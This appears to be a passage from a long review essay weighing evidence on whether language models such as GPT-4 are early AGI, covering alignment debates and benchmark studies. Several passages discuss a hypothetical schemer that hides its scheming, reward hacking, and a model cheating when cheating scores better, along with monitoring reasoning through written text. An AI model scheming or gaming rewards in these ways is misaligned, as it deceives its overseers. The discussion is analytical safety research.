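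A later commenter who agreed with much of the essay explained more exactly why obedient models are weak evidence. In the standard account, catastrophe requires an AI that has a complicated goal, works in situations that developers cannot rehearse and where one mistake could be disastrous, and is capable enough to make such a mistake. No system of the time met all these conditions, so the theories that predict catastrophe from advanced AI also predicted roughly the behaviour that people saw. This defence is fair, but it means that good behaviour before the dangerous point can hardly count against the theories, so their supporters need to say in advance what would.

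### The limit on danger as a limit on ability

Ruthenis made his boldest forecast at the fourth step, writing that developers could make language models 1,000 times larger without the models acquiring agency or ending the world, as long as they kept the training methods of 2023. He still worried about misuse, such as cheap mass surveillance by a dictatorship. He also thought the lack of agency that made the models safe would keep them from ever inventing whole new fields of science on their own, so anyone who removed that limit would also remove what kept them safe.

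Several critics thought he had set the threshold for important work too high, since AI that is fast and cheap could change the world without being cleverer than people. One commenter argued that a model which could write a decent essay one thought at a time was already doing something no human can, because people need many thoughts and some organisation to do it. The obvious next step was to use a scaffold to supply the organisation. If agency comes from scaffolds, the danger lies in ordinary code and readable text, and research on today's models applies directly to it.

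Ruthenis had already argued that a complicated scaffold that produced a real agent would no longer count as "just" a language model. That protects his forecast but removes much of its content, because if every powerful system built around a language model belongs to another category, nobody can use the claim that language models are safe to judge whether the next product is safe. The same problem makes the forecast hard to judge in hindsight. Later models far surpassed those of 2023, but they also had a great deal of training of another kind, so his forecast about the old methods has probably never been tested directly.

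The fifth step shows how this difficulty could matter in practice. Ruthenis describes an optimistic engineer who correctly concludes that current models are safe and stops thinking about safety. Later the engineer finds a flaw in the design and fixes it with a small adjustment, without noticing that the proof of safety depended on the flaw. The improved system passes its tests and the company scales it up, but it turns out to be a schemer that hides its scheming. Researchers are always looking for such flaws because they limit performance, so the whole industry is in effect searching for the change that would invalidate its own safety claims.

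The proponent of shard theory expected companies and society to deal with problems as they came up, and each success to carry over fairly well to the next model. Whether the proponent or Ruthenis is right depends on how abruptly dangerous planning would appear. If it emerges gradually, people will be able to study early, clumsy attempts at deception. If it appears suddenly, as it does for the engineer Ruthenis describes, they will get no such warning. In either case, earlier guarantees may no longer hold after a significant change to a model's design or training, and developers can address this with little effort by testing again after each such change.

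### GPT-4's grasp of human values

A related dispute concerns an older fear, that human values are too complicated to write into a machine. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, had long warned of this before language models. Yudkowsky gave the example of asking a genie to get your mother out of a burning building. The genie throws her out, because you forgot to say that you wanted her unharmed. Soares used Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, whose enchanted broom fills a cauldron as instructed and keeps going until the room floods. In a 2017 talk he called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

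GPT-4 rarely made this kind of mistake. Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore think alignment somewhat easier than they had. He expected them to reply that they had never doubted that a clever AI would understand human values, only that it would care about them. So he separated three things:

- an AI that understands what people value, but may keep this to itself or lie about it
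- an explicit function that people can consult, and that tells them how good or bad an outcome is
- an AI that tries to bring about the outcomes which the function rates highly

Barnett agrees that MIRI never thought mere understanding would be hard, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about anything. He argues that people could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get a judgment nearly as good as an average person's, and he quotes several old MIRI texts that describe building a function that makes such judgments as a hard problem in its own right.

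As evidence of what MIRI had expected, he also cited Bensinger, who admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted language ability like GPT-3's or GPT-4's so early, before AI could match people at general science. In 2010 someone remarked to Yudkowsky that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and he replied, "Well said." On that view, an AI that understood English would have been almost too dangerous to use. GPT-4 understood English well enough to be useful but was nowhere near able to control the Earth's destiny.

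Critics of Barnett's post did not accept that this made alignment look much easier. One recalled predicting, in late 2021 or early 2022, that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. But Barnett was asking about changes since 2007, and by the time of this prediction GPT-3 had been out since 2020 and much of the surprise had passed. Another commenter thought GPT-4's moral judgment followed from its fluency and huge store of knowledge and was not a separate achievement. This commenter took GPT-4 as slight evidence that parts of alignment are easier than expected. But simply predicting text had produced at least a weak form of general reasoning, so the commenter also took GPT-4 as massive evidence that capable AI is easier to build than expected, which should alarm anyone who fears such AI.

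People also meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly the answers people give when asked. In some of MIRI's writing, the phrase means what people would want if they knew and had reflected far more than anyone has, and nobody can check GPT-4's answers against that standard. Barnett thinks this higher standard is unreasonable, and points out that the burning-building story requires only the judgments you would make yourself.

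He has a good case on the historical question, but how much his function would help with a powerful AI is less clear. A function can agree with people about nearly every ordinary situation and still be wrong about a few strange ones. A person who consults it occasionally may never meet the errors, but a powerful planner that searches millions of plans for the highest score is quite likely to find them. GPT-4 agreed with people about ordinary situations, but nobody had tested its judgments against such a planner because none that powerful existed.

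Whether the models care is harder to settle. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, accepts that GPT-4's ethics might be fake, but thinks it more plausible that good behaviour generalises as it does in people. He calls this significant evidence about smarter systems, though not proof. A pessimistic character in the dialogue *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* compares GPT-4 to a captured alien whom people force to act in a play. She can learn her part perfectly without the audience learning anything about what she would do if she were much cleverer. One reader objected that the comparison assumes the point in dispute, because it puts an actress with her own goals behind the lines. If the network instead contains only the ability to produce the characters, the reader argued, a better network will produce better characters.

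The argument has continued with newer models. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* takes their record as evidence that getting AI to do what people intend "is basically happening", and compares the models to the world's smartest 12-year-old. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more guarded in his 2026 post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*. He counts dishonesty as unsolved, along with reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. He also rejects the idea that alignment is already good enough for people to hand the remaining work to AI.

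### Intelligence as a forklift

Barak had earlier disputed an assumption that Ruthenis shares with many optimists, that great intelligence comes with agency. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023) he observes that this is natural to expect of machines, because humans became better at choosing their own goals as they became cleverer. Physical strength, however, can come from a machine that has no goals of its own. With a forklift, Barak can lift more than the strength athlete Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300 kg yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds, though he is much weaker than she is.

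He thinks GPT models may be forklifts for thinking. Developers use the vast majority of the computing power to train a network to continue text, and almost any problem can be written as text to continue. The network could therefore become extremely good at solving problems without becoming an agent. A person can use it to pursue a goal, and so can an AI agent made by fine-tuning the same network or giving it a suitable prompt.

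Barak says this does not make the models harmless, but it does change the likely form of the danger. If most of an agent's intelligence comes from a tool that many others can use too, one all-powerful AI is less likely than many agents with competing aims. He adds that this might be no safer. Ruthenis would object that a system able to make major discoveries must choose and pursue goals along the way, so a mere tool that powerful cannot exist.

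The metaphor fits GPT-4 well, because most of its training consisted of predicting text. It fits later models less well to the extent that their developers reward them for completing tasks, since that training may teach a network to pursue outcomes. Barak's 2026 post treats the crowd of agents as a practical problem. He wants alignment researchers to look beyond a single model in a single conversation and study how to monitor systems with a vast number of agents.

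### A brain-like design

If the danger will not come from language models, someone should be able to say where it will come from, and Steven Byrnes gave the most detailed answer in 2025. He thinks that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns almost everything from experience. The algorithm must be simple enough for the human genome to specify, and evolution had little time to change it much after the human and chimpanzee lines separated. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rocket ships without being taught how. Byrnes expects researchers to find and build an algorithm of the same general kind.

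He argues that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which quickly brought them to a high level but naturally limits them to roughly what people already know. He points out that humans invented language, whereas a language model trained from a random start on data with no grammatical language would never begin to speak. Imitation is also the main reason he thinks recent models are basically fine, since they pick up human habits along with human knowledge. A brain-like AI would not use true imitation of this kind, so that reassurance would not apply to it.

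Byrnes expects the change to come suddenly, possibly from a small group that few people are watching. He guesses that a brain-like AGI could run at human speed on something like one gaming graphics card, and that developers could even train it from scratch on one. If so, controls on large data centres would do little to stop it. He also expects no long period in which companies adapt the AI to each job, because he thinks copies of it would learn the work themselves, as a person can learn industrial design.

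Critics asked why nobody had already found such a powerful method. Byrnes replied that simple inventions sometimes arrive years after they become possible, citing wheeled suitcases and the redesigned "torpedo" bats that baseball players adopted in 2025. These examples show that such delays can happen, but few people were trying to improve suitcases, whereas thousands of well-paid researchers are trying to improve AI.

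Other commenters objected to the theory itself. Researchers have built several alternatives to the Transformer that match its performance without clearly beating it. One commenter took this to mean that the details of the design matter little and most gains come from scale, though another noted that all the alternatives might share the same flaw. A third thought that the cortex does roughly what a Transformer does, and that the models lack counterparts to other parts of the brain. If so, AGI might be a language model with some additions, and Byrnes's distinction between the designs would matter much less.

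The claim that language models are limited to human knowledge is also open to doubt. Training on checkable answers can reward a model for a proof or a program that no human has found, and imitation can't explain what the model learns from that. Human knowledge is therefore not a fixed limit in every subject. But this training may leave out subjects where nobody can check the answer automatically, and how high the limit is in those subjects remains an open question.

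### How long a new paradigm would take

Sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus treat the need for a new approach as a reason to relax. One of Byrnes's readers felt the same, writing that if language models fell short, there was no compelling reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues against taking comfort from this, without claiming that language models will reach AGI.

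He asks how much of the present technology AGI would have to abandon, and arranges that technology as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, the Transformer from 2017 and chatbots trained on human feedback from 2022. AGI will probably share the older branches, since the brain is a neural network, and even LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning. On this view, the difference between kinds of system, which Ruthenis treats as a sharp boundary, is a matter of degree that depends on how recently they diverged.

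To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. In its simplest form, if the last breakthrough came *a* years ago, the chance that the next one is more than *t* years away is

*P*(wait > *t*) = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

The chance is one half when *t* equals *a*. In 2026 the Transformer was nine years old and modern deep learning was sixteen, so the median wait is nine years for another advance like the Transformer and sixteen for one like deep learning. The chance that the wait is over reaches a quarter when *t* is a third of *a*, which is three years for the first and about five for the second. Alexander thinks the real wait will be shorter, because the field has many more researchers than before and AI is beginning to help them. He also does not expect a long delay after the advance. Five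 years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they already have the computers now.

The rule is crude. In 2018, a year after the Transformer, it would have predicted another advance of that size within about a year. It also estimates only the wait for the next big advance, and AGI might take several more. Still, Alexander only needs to show that AGI isn't necessarily far off if it requires a new paradigm, and his calculation is enough for that. A commenter on Byrnes's essay reached a similar conclusion from the cost of computing. A training run with about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later, which would let many more people try out new designs at that scale. But based on such considerations alone, the commenter put the chance of AGI within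 ten years at no more than about 25%.

Byrnes and Alexander agree that the limits of language models are little reassurance, but they disagree about the speed of the transition. Byrnes expects a jump, while Alexander argues that new paradigms have mostly allowed scaling to continue once an old method stopped turning computing power into results. If language models stop improving, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try the ideas they already have, and then progress to resume from the same point at the old rate.

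### Observations that could tell the views apart

All of these views predict that a model will answer politely and follow instructions, so this behavior does not help to decide between them. Barnett offered to bet that models would soon judge outcomes about as reliably as people do, but many of his opponents expected that too. Training that rewards a model for results would be a more informative test. If a model gives sound ethical judgments in conversation but cheats when cheating scores better, then it knows human values without acting on them, as MIRI feared. If models still behave well after heavy training of this kind, that would strongly support Barnett's optimism.

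Another test is whether language models can do original research. If Ruthenis is right, systems trained by the methods of 2023 will not open up new fields, however large they become, and any system that does will also be capable of dangerous planning. His critics expect written reasoning and scaffolds to be enough for such research, without hidden planning. A model that made important discoveries while people could still steer it easily would be evidence against him. For the test to be fair, somebody has to decide beforehand which systems, given their scaffolds and training, still count as "just" language models.

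It also matters whether a model plans in the text it writes or internally, and a commenter on *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* proposed an experiment to test this. The experimenter gives a model a series of simple operations and lets it write down each intermediate result, then changes one result to a wrong number and asks for the correct final answer anyway. A model that depends on the text will carry the error forward, while one that still answers correctly must have done the calculation internally. The commenter guessed that a Transformer could manage only a limited number of hidden steps, probably fewer than its layers, and that a design that carries a hidden state from token to token would have no such limit. The results would show how much of a model's reasoning people can monitor by reading its text. This is especially valuable because the schemer Ruthenis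 describes behaves well on purpose, so good behaviour alone could never rule it out.

On Byrnes's view, language models will stall on work that nobody can imitate or check automatically, such as founding and running a company with no human help. If they go on to do such work, he is wrong about their ceiling. He also expects the decisive advance to start in small experiments with another kind of algorithm, which will quickly overtake the large models once it works. If language models stall but a new method only continues the old trend, he is right about the ceiling and Alexander is right about the pace.

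## Expert trials, examinations and benchmarks

In 2023 the case for calling GPT-4 an early AGI rested mostly on how well it did on tasks people had made up to test it, examinations written for humans, and benchmarks written for AI.

### Microsoft's trials of an early GPT-4

In 2022 a team at Microsoft began experimenting with a version of GPT-4 that was still in development. The team published its results in March 2023 in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper whose lead author was the machine-learning theorist Sébastien Bubeck. A New York Times story, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, describes several of the trials. The researchers asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 suggested placing the eggs on the book in three rows and laying the laptop on top as a flat base for the bottle and nail. It also wrote a rhyming proof that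 there are infinitely many prime numbers, a program that assessed a person's risk of diabetes, and a letter from Mahatma Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron's campaign for the US presidency.

Bubeck told Microsoft Research that GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn had convinced him. He had asked for it in TikZ, a language for making diagrams out of code, and GPT-4 produced an abstract but recognisable animal with a horn, a tail and legs. He was sure that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online for it to copy. A follow-up test is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that guess. The team deleted the code that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to turn the picture back into a unicorn, which it did. Even if the training data contained a TikZ unicorn, it probably didn't contain this altered version, and GPT-4 had to locate the head from the code.

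Bubeck preferred improvised tasks to benchmarks because GPT-4 might have seen the benchmark questions in training and most of them were too easy for it. GPT-4 outscored every human user of one website's mock interview for programming jobs at Amazon. He still thought it would be misleading to say that Amazon could hire it, since an interview designed for people doesn't test whether the candidate can remember what happened the day before.

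He also conceded that GPT-4 could not plan ahead, and illustrated this with the sum 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588. He would ask the model to change one digit so that the total became, for example, 615. A person can see that the total must grow by 27, and that changing 21 to 22 adds another 27. GPT-4 simply picked a digit and wrote that it would work. Once the wrong answer was in its context window, it made further mistakes justifying it.

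The team found that when the prompt told GPT-4 to write down every intermediate step, its accuracy on sums of this kind rose to 100% for numbers up to 40 and to 90% for numbers up to 200. So part of the weakness came from having to answer before doing any written work. But the steps of an ordinary sum are known in advance, whereas the digit puzzle requires trying possibilities and backtracking when they fail, and GPT-4 was bad at backtracking.

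According to *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* (Baum and Villasenor, 2023), the team's definition of AGI requires broad abilities at or above human level, "including reasoning, planning, and the ability to learn from experience". The team conceded that GPT-4 could not plan, and OpenAI acknowledged that it did not learn from experience. GPT-4 therefore lacked two of the three abilities named in the definition, so the team's word "incomplete" is an important part of its claim.

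Critics objected to the method. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called the paper an example of companies using the format of research for publicity, and noted that it describes itself as subjective and informal. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) that the paper showed interesting phenomena and then made "some really over-the-top claims". Marcus asked in Communications of the ACM whether a calculator might also count as an early and incomplete AGI. His more serious complaint was that outsiders could not test the claim, because OpenAI had not disclosed the model's design or training data. They could not repeat the trials either, because the team had used an early version that Microsoft described as more powerful than the public one.

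Hand-picked examples such as the restored horn can show that a model sometimes does a thing, but not how often it fails, and GPT-4 sometimes failed at very simple tasks. Wired's *What’s AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023) asked it for ten six-letter words with "k" as the third letter. In the printed exchange, only four of the ten fit the pattern, and one of those, "bekind", isn't a word. When asked which words broke the rule, GPT-4 missed two of the six that did and wrongly flagged three that didn't. This is partly because the model receives tokens instead of letters. But it also illustrates Brooks's warning about mistaking performance for competence, since a person who can write a rhyming proof can also find the third letter of "market".

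### The examination results

Examinations at least have fixed questions and a marking scheme. For its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 several dozen exams, mostly recent past papers or commercial practice papers. Hired graders marked the formal essays, and OpenAI estimated the percentage of human candidates each total score would have beaten.

| Examination | GPT-4 percentile | GPT-3.5 percentile |
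|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (for US lawyers) | about 90 | about 10 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | about 88 | about 40 |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | about 99 | about 63 |
| GRE Writing | about 54 | about 54 |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 99–100 | 31–33 |
| AP Calculus BC (advanced school course) | 43–59 | 0–7 |
| AP English Literature | 8–22 | 8–22 |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 6–12 | 10–19 |
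| Codeforces (programming contests) | below 5 | below 5 |

GPT-4 did best on exams that require a great deal of knowledge and a fairly standard way of applying it. It did badly in contests whose problems are meant to be unlike any that candidates have practised. It scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, which is the average score for blind guessing, since every question has five options. In about half of OpenAI's simulations of ten recent Codeforces contests, with ten attempts allowed per problem, it solved nothing, although Bubeck had called the model "absolutely superhuman at coding". On LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems and 3 of 45 hard ones.

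On the multiple-choice questions, the base model averaged 73.7% and the version tuned with human feedback averaged 74.0%. OpenAI says it did no training specifically for these exams, so nearly all of this performance came from learning to predict text. This supports the early-form view in one respect, because a single general method produced good marks in law, biology and art history, while earlier AI programs had needed separate engineering for each subject. Marcus agreed, in a piece for Communications of the ACM about the launch, that GPT-4 did "astonishingly well" on standardised tests. But he thought it was better than GPT-3.5 only in degree, because it was unreliable in the same ways.

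### How the comparison group changes the bar exam result

The bar exam result became the best known of these, and the one a later study most clearly corrected. Martínez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, noticed that OpenAI gave no source for placing GPT-4 at the 90th percentile. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, so he looked for a comparison group that would produce the figure. He accepted GPT-4's reported score of 298 out of 400 and changed only the comparison group.

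| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates in February | about 90 | about 95 | about 69 |
| Illinois candidates in July | about 68 | 86 | about 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | about 79 | about 42 |
| Candidates who passed | about 45 | about 69 | about 15 |

GPT-4's rank among February candidates matches OpenAI's claim, but most people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than other candidates. Even in July, the main sitting, about 23% of candidates nationally are repeating the exam, so Martínez next estimated the scores of first-timers alone. Official data imply that they average 287.6, and he inferred the spread of their scores from New York's pass mark and pass rate. GPT-4's score of 298 is only 10.4 points above that average, and is higher than 62% of first-timers' scores if those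 follow a bell curve.

Lawyers are the people who passed, so the last step removes everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. The 62% figure implies a standard deviation of about 34 points, and on that curve about 30% of first-timers score below 270. The share of successful candidates whom GPT-4 beat is then

(0.62 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.46

This agrees with the 45% in the results section of Martínez's article better than with the 48% in its abstract.

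The essays lower the overall figure, and their marks are the least certain part of the score. The graders were lawyers, but they had no training in marking the bar exam and no official marking guide, and at first they knew which answers came from GPT-4. If their marks were nine points too generous, GPT-4's essays would beat fewer than 5% of successful candidates' essays. The multiple-choice score is much more reliable. When Martínez repeated that part 50 times, GPT-4 averaged 75.6% correct, almost exactly the original figure, though the average ranged from 70.9% to 79.5% with other prompts.

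GPT-4 still passed by 28 points. By the same method, GPT-3.5 beat about 2% of first-timers, so GPT-4 is still a very large improvement. After the correction, the results no longer support the claim that GPT-4 outperformed most lawyers on the exam, especially on the essays, which resemble a lawyer's work more closely than the multiple-choice questions do. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* objects more broadly that any two bar exam questions are more like each other than like the tasks lawyers face. A model that has read thousands of similar questions may need much shallower reasoning than a human to get the same mark.

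### Contamination and the tests for it

The same doubt applies more strongly if the model has seen the actual questions. OpenAI checked for this by removing spaces and symbols from each question, picking three random stretches of 50 characters, and searching the training data for them. If any stretch appeared there, the company rescored the exam without that question and reported the lower of the two scores. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* calls this check brittle because it catches exact copies but can easily miss questions with new wording, names or numbers.

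A better test compares GPT-4's results on older and newer problems. Its training data mostly stopped in September 2021, so it can't have memorised many problems that appeared later. Soon after the launch, a programmer named Horace He gave it twenty easy Codeforces problems, and it solved all ten from before 2021 but none of the ten recent ones. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* reported that the model regularly solved easy problems from before September 5, 2021, but none from after September 12. When the prompt contained only a problem's title, GPT-4 supplied a link to the contest it came from, although it had no access to the internet.

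A lower score on new problems doesn't prove memorisation, because they might be harder than old ones. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) therefore also measured how often each problem appears on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If a model memorises solutions, it should do better on problems that many people have copied, but only on those from before the cutoff. The study tested GPT-4 on thousands of Codeforces problems and on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles. Among older problems of equal difficulty, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of GitHub mentions raised the odds of success by 4.5% on Codeforces and 47.8% on Project Euler. The effect was zero among newer Codeforces problems, and GPT-4 solved none of the newer Project Euler problems.

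This is strong evidence of contamination, although Roberts and colleagues accept that some unmeasured difference between old and new problems could contribute. Memorization does not explain all of GPT-4's performance, however, because on Codeforces problems from after the cutoff it still passed some tests, did better on the easier problems, and beat GPT-3.5.

*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) found a smaller drop for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In Java, the model solved 52.0% of the problems published before its cutoff but only 32.8% of later ones. In Scala, another programming language, the figures were 35.8% and 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which far fewer people use, the success rate was low throughout and didn't fall. We would expect this if the model had memorised solutions only in languages with many solutions online.

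Results on school mathematics were very different. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 new problems, without AI, in the style of GSM8k, a well-known public set of word problems. They also checked that the two sets were equally hard. People asked to pick the new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Volunteers solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones.

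Some models, particularly in the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8% lower on the new set. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing. Even Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. This rules out the simplest version of the minimal view, in which the models could only repeat stored answers. But OpenAI had included part of GSM8k's training set in GPT-4's training data, and the new problems were designed to match GSM8k's style. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 could solve new examples of a familiar kind of problem, but not that it could solve a new kind.

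Contamination greatly inflated scores on old programming contests but hardly affected the best models' scores on school arithmetic. The effect on most professional exams was somewhere in between, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how large it was, because the company has not published the training data.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Benchmarks also bear on whether a dangerous ability would appear gradually enough to warn developers. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Accuracy stays at the level of guessing as models grow, then climbs steeply. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models' results.

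Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jump may come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and the marker gives credit only if all five are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then

*P*(whole answer right) = *p*⁵

A model with 50% accuracy per digit gets a whole five-digit answer right 3% of the time. At 70% the figure is 17%, and at 90% it is 59%. Accuracy per digit rises by 20 points each time, but on a graph of fully correct answers the model seems to make almost no progress and then suddenly learn arithmetic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how such jumps disappear when researchers plot a smooth quantity instead, such as the probability the model assigns to each correct token.

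*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that this reply is an objection only to the conclusion that the change is unpredictable, not to all-or-nothing scoring. The distinction matters because much real work is all-or-nothing. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, and a twenty-step cyberattack fails if any step fails. With 90% reliability per step, a twenty-step task succeeds 12% of the time, and with 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Smooth improvement on individual steps can therefore produce a fairly sudden change in what a model can do, although measuring those steps would give some warning.

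Some jumps in performance also appear when researchers use a different measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different points in their training, using two collections of exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese. It tracked both accuracy and the probability that a model gave to the right answer. Both stayed flat until the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, fell below a certain value, and then both began to improve.

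*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives one possible cause of real jumps in ability. In its retrieval task, a Transformer can't solve a given difficulty level unless it has enough layers, so no choice of scoring would reveal partial ability in a smaller network. The task is artificial, and the result doesn't show that GPT-4 gained any particular skill this way. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and his co-authors themselves allowed that some real jumps might exist.

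OpenAI's own forecasts for GPT-4 show how far prediction could go. The company accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of short programming tasks from models with at most a thousandth, using the relation

−average of log(pass rate) = *α* · *C*⁻ᵏ

where *C* is the computing power used in training, and *α* and *k* are constants fitted to the smaller models. Taking the logarithm makes rare successes visible, so an improvement from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred counts as progress. But the method works only for problems that every model in the comparison solves at least once in many tries. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and an ability that is wholly absent from small models would be invisible to it. Extending a trend can also mislead. On a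 task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, until GPT-4 reversed the pattern.

The evidence therefore gives some support to the view that GPT-4 was an early form of general AI, since much of its ability followed a smooth trend that later models could be expected to continue. A dangerous ability could still appear with little warning, particularly if developers measure only whether a model completes the whole task.

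### A common factor, and the Turing test

Averaging scores across many benchmarks assumes that the benchmarks measure one thing, which needs checking. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use factor analysis, a statistical method, to summarise this tendency as a general factor. Researchers can apply the same method to AI models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Gignac and Szodorai define AGI by shared variance of this kind.

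If one factor accounted for most of the differences in models' benchmark scores, a model's results on a few benchmarks would help to predict its results on others. That would count against the idea that language models are collections of unrelated tricks, but it wouldn't explain why the scores rise together. If children aged five to fifteen all take the same tests in reading, arithmetic and drawing, the older ones will do better at nearly everything, and the strong common factor will largely reflect age. Language models differ widely in size and amount of training, which could have the same effect. A fairer test would compare models with similar amounts of training.

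A general factor also describes differences between models, not the level any of them has reached. Even if every model failed the hardest reasoning problems, their scores on other tests could be perfectly correlated. In OpenAI's exam results, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on most exams, which fits a general improvement, but it did no better on GRE Writing or the two AP English exams and slightly worse on the AMC 10. Two models are far too few to establish a general factor, and both came from the same company.

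The Turing test avoids the problem of choosing benchmarks by letting a human judge ask anything. The judge holds typed conversations and tries to tell the machine from the person. In the March 2025 test that Johnson mentions, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human well over half the time, so something must have made the model seem more human to them than the real people did. This result reflects the model's ability to imitate people and what judges expect of a human. To do well, a machine has to hide some of its abilities, since an instant answer to a long multiplication would show that it isn't human.

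## Experiments that change a familiar task

GPT-4 could solve new questions of a familiar kind, but either a general skill or a narrow procedure could produce that result. Some researchers therefore changed the task while keeping the skill it requires the same. For example, someone who understands addition can also add in an unfamiliar number base, if slowly, while a system that has only stored facts about ordinary sums cannot. If a model stays accurate after the change, its skill is probably general, whereas a sharp drop in accuracy suggests that it was probably relying on familiarity.

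The inference works only if the altered task is about as hard as the original and the model has understood what changed. Much of the argument over these experiments is about whether they meet those two conditions.

### Sums in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered 11 tasks and gave the original and altered versions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude and a version of Google's PaLM 2. One task was adding two-digit numbers. The method in base 9 is the same as in ordinary arithmetic, except that a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten, because there is no digit 9. To add 35 and 48, you add 5 and 8 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so you write 4 and carry 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 makes 8, so the answer is 84, where ordinary arithmetic gives 83.

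These are some of GPT-4's scores when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Change | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98% | 39% |
| Working out a program's output | Lists numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% |
| Logical deduction | Premises that contradict common sense | 99% | 83% |
| Placing objects on a map | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98% | 9% |
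| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | Five unusual word orders | 76% | 66–70% |

To check that the models understood the changes, Wu and colleagues also asked easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 got 90% of those right, so confusion about the instructions explains only a little of its drop. On the map task, GPT-4 passed the check every time but still put objects in the wrong places. The task was possible for a language model, since PaLM 2 scored 91% with the compass turned round, slightly more than on the normal map.

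Familiarity seems to explain the pattern better than difficulty does. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which almost nobody uses. GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn had impressed Microsoft's Sébastien Bubeck, but in the drawing task the model struggled to produce anything recognisable when asked for an upside-down or rotated unicorn.

The study did not test people, so its most important comparison relies on guesswork. Wu and colleagues suppose, plausibly, that people would also do worse under time pressure but would manage with enough time. They also accept that base 9 may be slightly harder, since its sums have more digits on average. GPT-4's results with worked examples are a better reason to doubt that it lacked the skill. With 16 examples in the prompt, its base-9 accuracy rose to 88%, though it scored almost 100% in base 10. So GPT-4 could mostly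 do the sums, but it needed more than a description of the rules.

Later models, at least the smaller ones, still have this weakness. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning fell from 75% to 41% when problems contained rules that contradicted what it knew. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) gave models tables in which some familiar facts were false. GPT-5.4-Mini's score did not fall when it only had to read one cell, but it fell 10 points on questions that needed some reasoning and 19 on the hardest. Stronger models did better in that study but did not close the gap. The gap may not be the same size in the largest models of late 2026.

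### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted which mistakes language models would make from how they are trained. A system trained to predict internet text should do better at tasks common on the internet, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood.

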